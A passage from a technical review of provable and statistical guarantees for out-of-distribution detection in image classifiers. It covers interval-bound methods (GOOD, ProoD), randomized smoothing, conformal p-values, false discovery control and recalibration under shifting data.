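The bell curves for anomalies must be wider than those for normal data. The anomaly density then dominates far from all the data, and the confidence falls to $1/K$, a uniform guess over the $K$ classes. Meinke and Hein also derived a bound that holds throughout a ball around a given input. For images of random noise, it kept confidence within 10% of a uniform guess. Every other detector they tested gave high confidence somewhere in those balls on at least one dataset. But the bound was too weak to use around natural photographs.

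### Attacks that make an anomaly look normal

An attacker can use projected gradient descent (PGD) to try to make a detector accept an anomaly. The attacker computes how the classifier's confidence responds to each pixel, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence, and repeats. After each step, the attacker trims any change that exceeds the allowed size.

Adversarial attacks work even on networks that have learned from sample anomalies. The standard way to train such a network is outlier exposure, in which the developer adds a large set of unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tried this with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The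 network had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, but became highly confident after an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about two and a half of the usual 255 brightness levels. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the attack lowered the AUROC from 0.976 to 0.037, which means the network was nearly always more confident on an attacked house number than on a CIFAR-10 image.

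One response is to attack the sample anomalies during training so that the network learns to resist. Two methods of this type, ACET and ATOM, seemed almost perfect in published tests. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked the published models again with a wider range of methods. ATOM's AUROC against SVHN fell from 0.996 to 0.086, even though the attack radius was only a third of the one used in training. This training makes confidence almost flat around anomalies, so the gradient can be exactly zero, and an attack that follows the gradient then stops making progress. A failed attack may therefore show only that it started from a bad point. Ruling out all attacks requires an upper bound on the confidence.

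### Interval bounds, step by step

The usual way to get this upper bound is interval bound propagation. It starts from a box in which each pixel may lie anywhere between $x_i - \epsilon$ and $x_i + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius, and computes a range for every number inside the network. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ produces

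$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so one simply applies it to both ends of each range. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for the output, for roughly the cost of running the network twice.

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad g = 1 - 2h_1 - 3h_2.$$

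A high $g$ means that the input looks normal. Let the anomaly be $x = (0.9, 0.3)$ and the radius 0.05.

| Quantity | Value at $x$ | Range from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.9 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| $h_1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| $h_2$ | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| $g$ | −0.8 | −1.3 to −0.3 |

The upper bound on $g$ uses the lowest values of $h_1$ and $h_2$, because both have negative weights: $1 - 2(0.5) - 3(0.1) = -0.3$. This bound is valid, but the true maximum is −0.5. The lowest $h_1$ requires $x_2 = 0.35$ and the lowest $h_2$ requires $x_2 = 0.25$, so no input gives both. Interval bounds track each unit's range separately and ignore that the two units share an input. The ReLUs don't contribute to the gap here, since their arguments stay positive throughout the box. Substituting for $h_1$ and $h_2$ therefore gives $g = 4 - 5x_1 - x_2$, which is largest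 at $x_1 = 0.85$ and $x_2 = 0.25$, where it equals −0.5.

In a deep network the slack builds up from layer to layer, as *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains. If the absolute weights feeding each unit add up to 5, a half-width of 0.01 can grow to $0.01 \times 5^5$, or about 31, after five layers, which is too wide to be useful. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) reports that the method fails on networks trained in the ordinary way. The solution is to include the bound in the training objective, so that the network learns weights that keep the ranges narrow. Other methods compute tighter bounds but take more computation, and according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the recent leading methods for certified training are still based on interval bounds.

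### GOOD: training the whole classifier to have a low bound

Bitterwolf and colleagues applied this idea to anomalies in a method they call GOOD, for guaranteed out-of-distribution detection. Since only differences between logits affect softmax confidence, GOOD computes an upper bound $u_{kl}$ on $f_k - f_l$ over the whole box for each pair of classes $k$ and $l$. It subtracts the two classes' final weights before taking bounds, which removes some of the slack. The confidence anywhere in the box is then at most

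$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-u_{kl}}}, \qquad \text{with } u_{kk} = 0.$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.97, the classifier's confidence is at most $1/(1 + 9e^{-0.97})$, or 22.7%. One GOOD model has this guaranteed bound for the chimpanzee photograph at a radius of 0.01. A uniform guess would give each class 10%.

Training has to push these bounds down, and at first they can be several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary classification loss. GOOD therefore takes the largest of them, $u = \max_{k,l} u_{kl}$, and uses the loss

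$$\log\left(\frac{u^2}{2} + 1\right).$$

At $u = 1{,}000$ this loss is only about 13, so it does not outweigh everything else. For small $u$ it is close to $u^2/2$ and still pushes $u$ towards zero. The full objective is the usual classification loss on normal images plus a constant times the average of this loss over the sample anomalies. Bitterwolf and colleagues increase the radius and the constant gradually, because training can fail if both start at their full values.

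The sample anomalies came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures that, even after filtering, still contained some of the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10. A network trained to have low confidence on every dog among the anomalies will also lose confidence on the dogs in CIFAR-10. The quantile version of GOOD deals with this by ranking the anomalies in each training batch by their loss. GOOD80 applies the loss for the whole box to the 80% with the lowest values, and for the other 20% it penalizes high confidence only on the image itself.

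Results vary greatly by task. With house numbers as the normal data and CIFAR-10 photographs as anomalies, the full version, GOOD100, reached an AUROC of 0.997 without attacks and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.981 against any change of up to 0.03 per pixel value. Its accuracy on the house numbers was 96.3%. When the two datasets swapped roles, its AUROC without attacks was only 0.755, compared with 0.877 for an ordinary network. A third test used handwritten digits as normal data and letters as anomalies. The network had never seen a letter in training, yet its AUROC was 0.990 without attacks. The guaranteed AUROC was only 0.033, but that test allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, nearly a third of the brightness range, and some letters already look like digits.

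### ProoD: a small certified network beside an ordinary one

GOOD needs narrow ranges throughout the classifier, which limits it to fairly shallow networks. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 90%, compared with 95% for standard networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Meinke and colleagues could not get its accuracy above 25%.

Their method, ProoD, divides the work between two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability $p(\text{in} \mid x) = 1/(1 + e^{-g(x)})$ that the input is normal. An ordinary classifier of any design estimates the class on the assumption that the input is normal. For an anomalous input, the model treats all classes as equally likely, so the combined probability is

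$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{in})\,p(\text{in} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\big).$$

Even if an attacker has complete control over the classifier, its output $p(y \mid x, \text{in})$ cannot exceed 1. Substituting 1 gives

$$\max_{x'} p(y \mid x') \le \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x'} p(\text{in} \mid x') + \frac{1}{K},$$

where $x'$ ranges over the box. Only the discriminator appears on the right, so only the discriminator needs interval bounds.

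Suppose the two-input network above is the discriminator and there are ten classes. Its bound of −0.3 on $g$ means that $p(\text{in} \mid x')$ is at most 0.426, so the confidence is at most $0.9 \times 0.426 + 0.1 = 0.483$. The true maximum of $g$, −0.5, gives 0.440, which the model would reach if the classifier were fully certain at that point.

The discriminator has five layers and takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for the GOOD network. During its training, the loss uses normal images unchanged, but for the sample anomalies it uses the upper bound on $g$ over the whole box. The developers then hold the discriminator fixed while they train the classifier with outlier exposure.

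Training gives normal and anomalous images equal weight, as if half of all inputs were anomalous. This makes the discriminator rate inputs as anomalous too readily, so Meinke and colleagues add a constant $\Delta$ to $g$ after training. Adding $\Delta = 3$, the value they used on CIFAR-10, multiplies the odds that an input is normal by about 20. This helps ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee. In the example, it would raise the bound on confidence from 0.483 to 0.943.

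ProoD also lowers confidence far from the data, by forcing all the discriminator's output weights to be negative. The last hidden units come out of a ReLU, so they cannot be negative, and far out along a path each is either constant or growing. If at least one is growing, the negative weights drive $g$ towards minus infinity, so $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ goes to 0 and the confidence goes to $1/K$. In the example, multiplying $x$ by ten gives $(9, 3)$, so $h_1 = 6$, $h_2 = 11$ and $g = -44$.

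The proof requires at least one hidden unit to grow, but in some directions in the example, none does. Along $(-\beta, 0)$, both units stay at zero and $g$ remains 1 however large $\beta$ becomes. Meinke and colleagues ran 100 attacks on a real discriminator to search for such directions and found none. For images, low confidence at infinity need not improve detection, because software usually scales inputs to a fixed range, as Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*.

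### How much the guarantees are worth

Researchers compare methods by their guaranteed AUROC, the probability that a random normal image gets a higher confidence than the proven upper bound for the whole box around a random anomaly. The attacked AUROC replaces that bound with the highest confidence that attacks have found in the box. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the two. The following results from Meinke and colleagues use CIFAR-10 as the normal data, SVHN as the anomalies and a radius of 0.01.

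| Detector | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Clean AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.01% | 0.938 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 0.973 | 0 | 0.000 |
| ACET | 93.43% | 0.993 | 0 | 0.046 |
| ATOM | 93.63% | 0.944 | 0 | 0.241 |
| GOOD80 | 87.39% | 0.908 | 0.434 | 0.768 |
| GOOD100 | 86.96% | 0.626 | 0.349 | 0.363 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 0.726 | 0.656 | 0.664 |
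| ProoD | 94.99% | 0.983 | 0.533 | 0.541 |

ProoD matches the accuracy and clean AUROC of the best ordinary methods and adds a guarantee that they lack. Its guaranteed AUROC and its AUROC under attack are nearly equal, so a tighter proof could raise the guarantee only slightly. GOOD80 has a lower guarantee, but its true worst case could be anywhere between 0.434 and 0.768, and it may well be more robust than ProoD.

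However, the guarantee is weak. A detector that scored images at random would have a worst-case AUROC of 0.5, since changing an image could not affect its score. ProoD guarantees only slightly more than that, but with CIFAR-100 as the normal data it guarantees only 0.197.

ProoD gave better results on larger photographs. Its accuracy was 97.25% on Restricted ImageNet, which contains full-size photographs of nine types of animals. Its clean, guaranteed and attacked AUROCs were 0.998, 0.674 and 0.679 against photographs of aircraft, and 0.999, 0.657 and 0.662 against cars. They were 0.969, 0.575 and 0.580 against flowers, perhaps because many of the normal photographs show insects sitting on flowers.

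A vehicle or clinic has to choose a threshold, though, and the guarantee disappears when it does. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the proven upper bound on ProoD's miss rate was 100% for house numbers, aircraft, cars and flowers. A tighter bound would not have helped, because attacks got every one of these images past the detector.

An AUROC of 0.674 can go with a miss rate of 100%. Suppose the detector flags every image with a confidence below 0.6, which includes 5% of normal images, and the proven upper bound on confidence is 0.95 for every anomaly. The proof then does not guarantee that the detector will flag any anomalies. But if two thirds of normal images have a confidence above 0.95, the guaranteed AUROC is still about 0.67. To guarantee detections, the clinic would have to raise the threshold above 0.95, which would flag a third of its normal images.

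Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method can usefully bound misses at a fixed threshold, but their discriminator on its own does a little better than this suggests. At 5% false alarms, it was guaranteed to miss at most 65.2% of flowers, 67.8% of aircraft and 63.7% of cars, so it is certain to flag about a third of these anomalies whatever the attacker does within the radius. Without an attack, however, it still misses more than half of them, while the full ProoD model misses 18.5% of the flowers and almost none of the aircraft and cars. A developer could run both and flag an input when either one does. This would keep the discriminator's guarantee and the full model's performance without an attack, but the false alarm rate could rise to up to 10%.

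### Smoothing, which works with any classifier

Randomized smoothing avoids the need for specially trained networks. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier $F$ on each noisy copy and averages the results:

$$G(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x + \delta)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If the input changes slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies mostly overlaps with the old one, so the average cannot change much. No class probability in $G$ can rise by more than $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/\sigma$ per unit of Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixels. GOOD and ProoD instead limit the largest change to any one pixel value.

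Franco and colleagues use this to bound the confidence around an anomaly in a system called DISTRO. Let $p$ be the smoothed confidence at $x$. If $p$ is above one half, the predicted class cannot change within a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Multiplying this distance by the maximum slope gives their bound on the confidence anywhere within it:

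$$p + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

At $p = 0.6$ the bound is 0.80. At $p = 0.66$ it is 0.99, and at slightly higher values of $p$ it exceeds 1, so it no longer constrains a probability. The bound over the full radius is therefore useful only for anomalies with a smoothed confidence between 0.5 and about 0.66. The radius is also tiny. At $p = 0.6$, with the $\sigma = 0.12$ of the paper's experiments, it is 0.03 for the whole image. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, shifts each value by about a seventh of one brightness level.

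*Fortifying Time Series* (2026), which certifies anomaly detection in sequences of measurements, uses a different form of the bound that never exceeds 1. The transformed score $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $R$ over a distance $R$, so the confidence is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) + R/\sigma)$. For $p = 0.66$ and the full radius, this gives 0.80 instead of 0.99.

DISTRO puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of the classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value, its guaranteed AUROC averaged 0.595 over several sets of anomalies. This is practically the same as ProoD's 0.596, as expected, because the discriminator provides the guarantee in both. The attacked AUROC rose from 0.642 with ProoD to 0.832 with DISTRO. Some of that gain may not be real, because the denoiser involves random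 noise, which Franco and colleagues acknowledge makes standard attacks less effective.

They also report a guaranteed AUROC of 0.890 for Euclidean distance, against 0.524 for ProoD. These figures are not comparable with the others. They gave anomalies with $p$ below one half a score of 0, the best possible result, without computing a bound for them. The slope limit holds for those inputs too, so they could have computed a bound at some fixed distance. They also used upper bounds for the normal images, whereas a worst-case guarantee should compare the anomalies' upper bounds with the normal images' actual scores.

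Smoothing also requires a lot of computation. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the average is an estimate. Certifying every frame from a camera that records ten frames a second would require 100,000 runs of the network every second. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes letting a substitute that needs less computation accept most inputs and computing the full certificate less often, while controlling how often the substitute accepts an input that is not robust.

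### ROSS: robust in tests, without a proof

Using noise takes much less computation if one gives up the proof. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, make only 25 noisy copies of each input and score each copy with an existing detector. Their method, ROSS, takes the median of these scores and also measures how widely they scatter, on the theory that a network's scores are less stable around anomalies. Only inputs whose median score already looks normal get a bonus, which is larger when the scores scatter less. The bonus is restricted to these inputs because some far anomalies have scores that are stable but low.

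ROSS raised the AUROC of one detector from 0.179 to 0.588 in tests with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, three times ProoD's radius. With attacks of 2/255, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.810. ROSS also resists the opposite attacks, which make normal inputs look anomalous. Someone could use these attacks to stop a car by setting off false alarms, and GOOD and ProoD offer no protection against them.

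ROSS's 0.588 is higher than ProoD's guaranteed 0.533, but it only shows how well ROSS withstood the attacks that were tried. In the main tests, those attacks targeted the underlying detector's score, not the complete ROSS score. The choice of target can make a large difference. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a related score that recognises attacked images by how unstable the network's predictions are. Its AUROC was 0.80 against an ordinary attack of 4/255 but 0.09 when the attack also aimed for stable predictions, although those attacks fooled the classifier less often.

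### Later certified work

ProoD's figures still appear to be the best for this kind of guarantee. Franco and colleagues later retrained ATOM and reported a much higher guaranteed AUROC of 0.976 at a radius of 0.01, but they also reported an AUROC of 0.628 under attack at the same radius. A guaranteed AUROC cannot be higher than the AUROC measured under attack, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong, or they refer to different scores.

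A network is 1-Lipschitz if its score can never change by more than the distance the input moves, so an anomaly whose score is 0.5 below the threshold will still be detected after any change smaller than 0.5. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) builds a detector from such networks. It derives a guaranteed AUROC from the clean scores, without interval bounds or noisy copies, and the guarantee covers attacks on both normal and anomalous inputs. The weakness of this approach is that the certificates can be small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on these networks, explains that multiplying the limits of the individual layers usually gives an overly pessimistic limit for the whole network.

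*Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations* (Zhang et al., 2025) considers natural changes to an input, which are closer to what happens on a road than arbitrary changes to its pixels. The paper's tool treats the detector as a black box, estimates from samples how fast its score can change, and adds a safety factor. If the estimate is still too low, the guarantee may fail.

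A detector can also be called "certified" when the guarantee covers only false alarms. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose certified limit on false alarms held under attack while its detection rate fell to 0.4%.

### What the certificates leave out and why their authors defend them

A change of 0.01 per pixel value is barely visible. A proof for changes this small covers an attacker who tampers with an image file, and perhaps some camera noise, but not a new viewing angle or a different scanner. At a radius of 8/255, the guaranteed AUROC of ProoD's discriminator against house numbers falls from 0.656 to 0.525.

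The methods also depend on the sample anomalies used for training. Meinke and colleagues switched to OpenImages after the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew that collection because of offensive labels. With OpenImages, ProoD's clean AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 dropped from 0.960 to 0.898, although the guarantee improved slightly. Large, varied collections of everyday photographs exist, but it is much less clear what a manufacturer should use to represent the diseases its chest X-ray classifier has never seen.

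Each certificate also covers only inputs near an anomaly that the developer already has. A car could compute the bound for each new frame as it drives, but this would help little, because the detector already flags low-confidence frames, and the bound for a high-confidence frame is at least as high as its confidence. A developer can measure how many anomalies in a test set have a useful certificate and argue that future anomalies will resemble those in the test set. That argument is statistical. Choosing a threshold that limits false alarms also requires a statistical argument, for which conformal methods are available.

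Bitterwolf, Meinke and their colleagues nevertheless make a reasonable case for such proofs, mainly because testing detectors with attacks has proved unreliable. ATOM and ACET seemed almost perfectly robust until someone attacked them differently, and Bitterwolf and colleagues concede that their own attacks may also have overestimated the robustness of some detectors. A proven upper bound on confidence avoids this problem because it holds for every attack within the certified radius. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness still does not amount to security, and the proof indeed gives no guarantee against an attacker who exceeds the radius.

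They also found that the guarantees carry over to new kinds of anomalies. The CIFAR-10 discriminator was trained with anomalies from OpenImages, but its bounds were still meaningful for images of house numbers and classrooms. These guarantees also reduce accuracy less than certifying that a classifier's answers on normal images will not change. An earlier network certified in that way had an accuracy of 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, while GOOD80 reached 90.1% at a slightly larger radius.

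A manufacturer can add the discriminator to a classifier that is already in use, without retraining the classifier. On Restricted ImageNet, this left the accuracy unchanged at 97.10% and gave guaranteed AUROCs of 0.501 against flowers, 0.579 against cars and 0.597 against aircraft. These are about 0.08 lower than with joint training, and the guarantee for flowers is no better than chance.

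## Statistical guarantees on false alarms and misses

ProoD's guarantee no longer holds when a developer sets the threshold for 5% false alarms, and the 5% is itself only an estimate from test images. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can turn such an estimate into a guarantee. It works with any network and any score, and needs only a calibration set. Similar reasoning gives a bound on misses if a collection of recorded failures is available.

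### Ranking a new input among normal ones

Take a detector with a fixed anomaly score $s$ and a calibration set of $n$ normal inputs, whose scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration scores at least as high as the new one. The detector flags $x$ when $p(x) \le \alpha$, the chosen level. If four of 999 calibration X-rays score at least as high as a new X-ray, its p-value is 5/1,000, and a detector working at the 1% level flags it.

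The proof that this limits false alarms uses only the ranks. If the new input is normal and exchangeable with the calibration set, its score is equally likely to be the highest of all $n+1$ scores, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. If it is the $k$th highest and there are no ties, exactly $k-1$ calibration scores lie above it, so its p-value is $k/(n+1)$. The p-value is therefore equally likely to take each of the values $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \dots, 1$. Of these $n+1$ values, $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$ are at or below $\alpha$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The probability of a false alarm is then

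$$\frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes flags rarer. Without the 1 in the numerator, an input that scored higher than every calibration example would get a p-value of zero, and the detector would flag it at any level.

This argument does not depend on how good the score is. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses a fairly elaborate score. It transforms an image several times at random, measures how far the network's response departs from the response it learned to give for normal images, and adds up the errors. The false-alarm bound still follows from the ranks, as long as the random transformations of the calibration images and the new image come from the same distribution.

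A p-value of 0.4 means that about 40% of the calibration inputs look at least as unusual as the input being tested. It does not mean that the input has a 40% chance of being normal, because an X-ray showing an unseen disease may also have a p-value of 0.4.

### The calibration set actually in hand

The proof treats both the calibration set and the new input as random, so it guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ only on average over many hospitals that each collect their own calibration set. A single hospital has only one such set, and the false-alarm rate it produces may exceed $\alpha$.

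Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use an earlier result to describe how much this rate varies. If the inputs are independent and the scores continuous, the true false-alarm rate for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution:

$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor.$$

With 999 calibration inputs and a 1% level, $\ell$ is 10 and the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3%. The detector flags every input that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score, so the true rate depends on that one score. About 46% of calibration sets give a true rate above 1%, and about 7% give one above 1.5%.

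Larger calibration sets reduce the spread, but slowly. Relative to the level, it is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so rare false alarms need large sets:

| Calibration inputs | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Rate that 1 in 20 sets exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.99% | 2.98% |
| 999 | 1% | 0.31% | 1.57% |
| 9,999 | 1% | 0.10% | 1.17% |

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, using more than 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They divided the photographs into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and, for each set, measured the false-alarm rate at the 10% level on the remaining 520,000 or so. The 53 rates varied around 10% almost exactly as the Beta distribution predicts. For calibration sets of this size, that distribution has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

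A hospital that wants a guarantee for its own calibration set can use a higher threshold, such as flagging only inputs that score above the fifth-highest of its 999 calibration scores. Across calibration sets, the true false-alarm rate then follows a Beta(5, 995) distribution, which averages 0.5% and stays below 1% for about 97% of sets. The hospital can therefore state with about 97% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1%, but it will miss some anomalies that score between the fifth- and tenth-highest calibration scores.

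This calculation is for one threshold fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that, with probability $1-\delta$, are valid at every level at once, a property they call calibration-conditional validity. The true false-alarm rate at the $i$th-highest calibration score behaves like the $i$th smallest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1. Bates and colleagues find upper limits $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that, with probability $1-\delta$, the $i$th smallest number is at most $b_i$ for every $i$. They then replace the p-value $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$.

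Inputs are flagged when their p-values are small, so the choice of limits matters most for the smallest p-values. With 1,000 calibration inputs and $\delta = 10\%$, the preferred limits raise a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible one from 0.001 to 0.0046. A standard alternative, which adds the same amount to every p-value, would raise the smallest to about 0.04, so a detector working at the 1% level could never flag anything.

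### Corrected benchmark scores

Published AUROCs are also subject to sampling error, because researchers estimate the false-alarm rates behind them from a limited number of normal test images. Novello and colleagues therefore replace each estimated false-alarm rate with an upper bound that holds at every threshold with probability $1-\delta$, then use these bounds to compute what they call the conformal AUROC.

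At the 99% confidence level, the correction usually lowers a detector's measured performance by 0.01 to 0.02. On one set of near anomalies for CIFAR-10, the result for nearest-neighbour distance fell from 0.907 to 0.897 and that for softmax confidence from 0.877 to 0.866. These reductions are modest, but a new method's claimed lead over the previous best is often less than 0.01. On ADBench, a benchmark whose test sets are generally much smaller, the corrections were larger and varied more between datasets.

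The correction makes the estimate of false alarms more conservative but does not change the detection rates. Novello and colleagues calculate those rates from the benchmark's anomalies, so a conformal AUROC of 0.897 still describes performance on those anomalies. The correction is also similar for all methods, so it seldom changes which one scores highest. It is more useful for justifying a number in a safety case than for choosing between detectors.

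### How small a level the data can support

With $n$ calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which is 1/1,000 when $n = 999$. A detector with this calibration set and a false-alarm level of 1/2,000 would never flag anything.

Driving requires very low false-alarm levels. A camera system that scores ten frames a second scores 36,000 an hour, so a 1% level allows 360 false alarms an hour. A level of one in a million allows about one false alarm every 28 hours, but a p-value that small requires at least 999,999 normal calibration examples. A million frames from a few drives would not be enough, because consecutive video frames are far from independent.

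### Testing many inputs at once

A radiology department that checks a day's images together may want to limit the share of its flags that are wrong. The false discovery rate is the expected share of normal inputs among the flagged ones, counted as zero if there are no flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the inputs with the first $k$ p-values.

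Suppose ten images have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.035 and 0.06, with the other five above 0.1, and $q$ is 10%. The cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.1. The fourth p-value, 0.035, is the largest that falls below its cut-off, 0.04, so the procedure flags the first four images.

The usual proof of this procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they are all computed by ranking new inputs against the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more anomalous than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate stays at or below $q$ despite this dependence, though again only on average over calibration sets.

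One practical problem is that a large batch needs a large calibration set. With 1,000 images and $q = 10\%$, the first cut-off is 0.0001, but 999 calibration images cannot produce a p-value below 0.001. The cut-off reaches 0.001 only at the tenth image in the ranking, so the procedure would flag either at least ten images or none. To flag a single anomaly among 1,000 images, the department needs at least 9,999 calibration images.

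The 10% limit on the share of flags that are false applies to the average day, not to all flags pooled together. Suppose a department checks 200 images a day and meets an anomaly about once every five days. About 20 of every 25 days then have no anomaly, so any flag on those days is false. The procedure allows a 10% chance of at least one flag on each of those days, so about two of the 20 will have one. Even if the detector catches all five anomalies and makes no other mistakes, two of its seven flags are false, or 29%.

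Fisher's combination test asks whether a batch contains any anomalies at all, which a hospital might want to know after a scanner's software update. It adds up $-2\log p$ over the batch and raises an alarm if the total is too large for $m$ independent p-values. Here the dependence does matter, because an unlucky calibration set shifts all the p-values slightly in the same direction and the sum accumulates the shifts. Bates and colleagues show that for large samples, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has a true rate of

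$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+m/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If the batch is a tenth the size of the calibration set, the true rate is 5.8%, which is tolerable. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, it is 20.5% on average, and for the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets it exceeds 71%. They also derive a corrected version of the test that restores the 5%.

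### Combining several scores

Different scores catch different anomalies, so it makes sense to use more than one, but adding them up can hide an anomaly. Suppose two scores each follow a standard bell curve for normal inputs, and an anomaly raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The sum has the same distribution as it does for normal inputs, so a detector based on it flags these anomalies no more often than it flags normal inputs.

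Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead compute a conformal p-value for each of $K$ scores and sort them. They flag the input if, for any $i$, the $i$th smallest p-value is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\, i}{K\,(1+\epsilon)\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K\right)}.$$

The sum in the denominator allows for any dependence between the scores, which can be strong because they all come from the same image. The factor $1+\epsilon$ allows for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance. If the set is large enough, the false-alarm rate given that set is at most $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$.

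These allowances make the test strict. With 11 scores, $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the test flags an image if one p-value is below about 0.0015 or if all 11 are below about 0.017. A smaller $\epsilon$ raises these cut-offs but requires a larger calibration set.

In their experiments, the combination made detection much more even across different kinds of anomalies. They used CIFAR-10 as the normal data, four other collections as anomalies and a false-alarm rate of 10%. With one type of network, the energy score caught 96.9% of one collection but only 42.4% of another, which consisted of house numbers. A combination of nine scores caught between 94.6% and 97.8% of each collection. These collections differ from CIFAR-10 in much more than their classes, so the results do not show that combining scores would help detect an unseen disease on an ordinary X-ray.

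Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, use a different rule. They convert each p-value to a position on a bell curve, then apply a likelihood-ratio test that assumes an anomaly shifts every score in the suspicious direction. In their experiments, this test detected more anomalies than Fisher's method, Benjamini–Hochberg and three other standard rules. The test treats the scores as independent, which Reehorst and Schniter do not expect to be true in practice. A wrong independence assumption need not invalidate the false-alarm guarantee, because once a developer has fixed the combining rule, they can rank the combined score among fresh calibration examples like any other score.

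### When normal inputs change

All these guarantees fail if new normal inputs no longer resemble the calibration set. Balachandran measured the effect in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using features from 96 combinations of networks and datasets. When he calibrated detectors on training data, whose features varied less than those of new inputs, the false-alarm rate was 19.4% instead of the nominal 10%. Calibrating on fresh inputs from the same source as the test data lowered the rate to 10.0%.

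A hospital could try to recalibrate on its most recent images without labelling them. Balachandran proves that this has an unavoidable drawback. Suppose the old threshold flagged 10% of normal images, and it now flags 14.5% of all images. Two explanations would produce identical unlabelled scores. A software update may have changed the normal images, or the normal images may be the same while 5% of all images show a new disease and score like the most unusual tenth of normal ones, which makes the flagged share $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.145$.

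To keep false alarms at 10% under the first explanation, the hospital can flag only 10 of every 14.5 images above the old threshold. Under the second, every diseased image is above that threshold and looks like the others there, so the hospital catches at most 69% of them. For an anomalous share $\pi$, the general limit is

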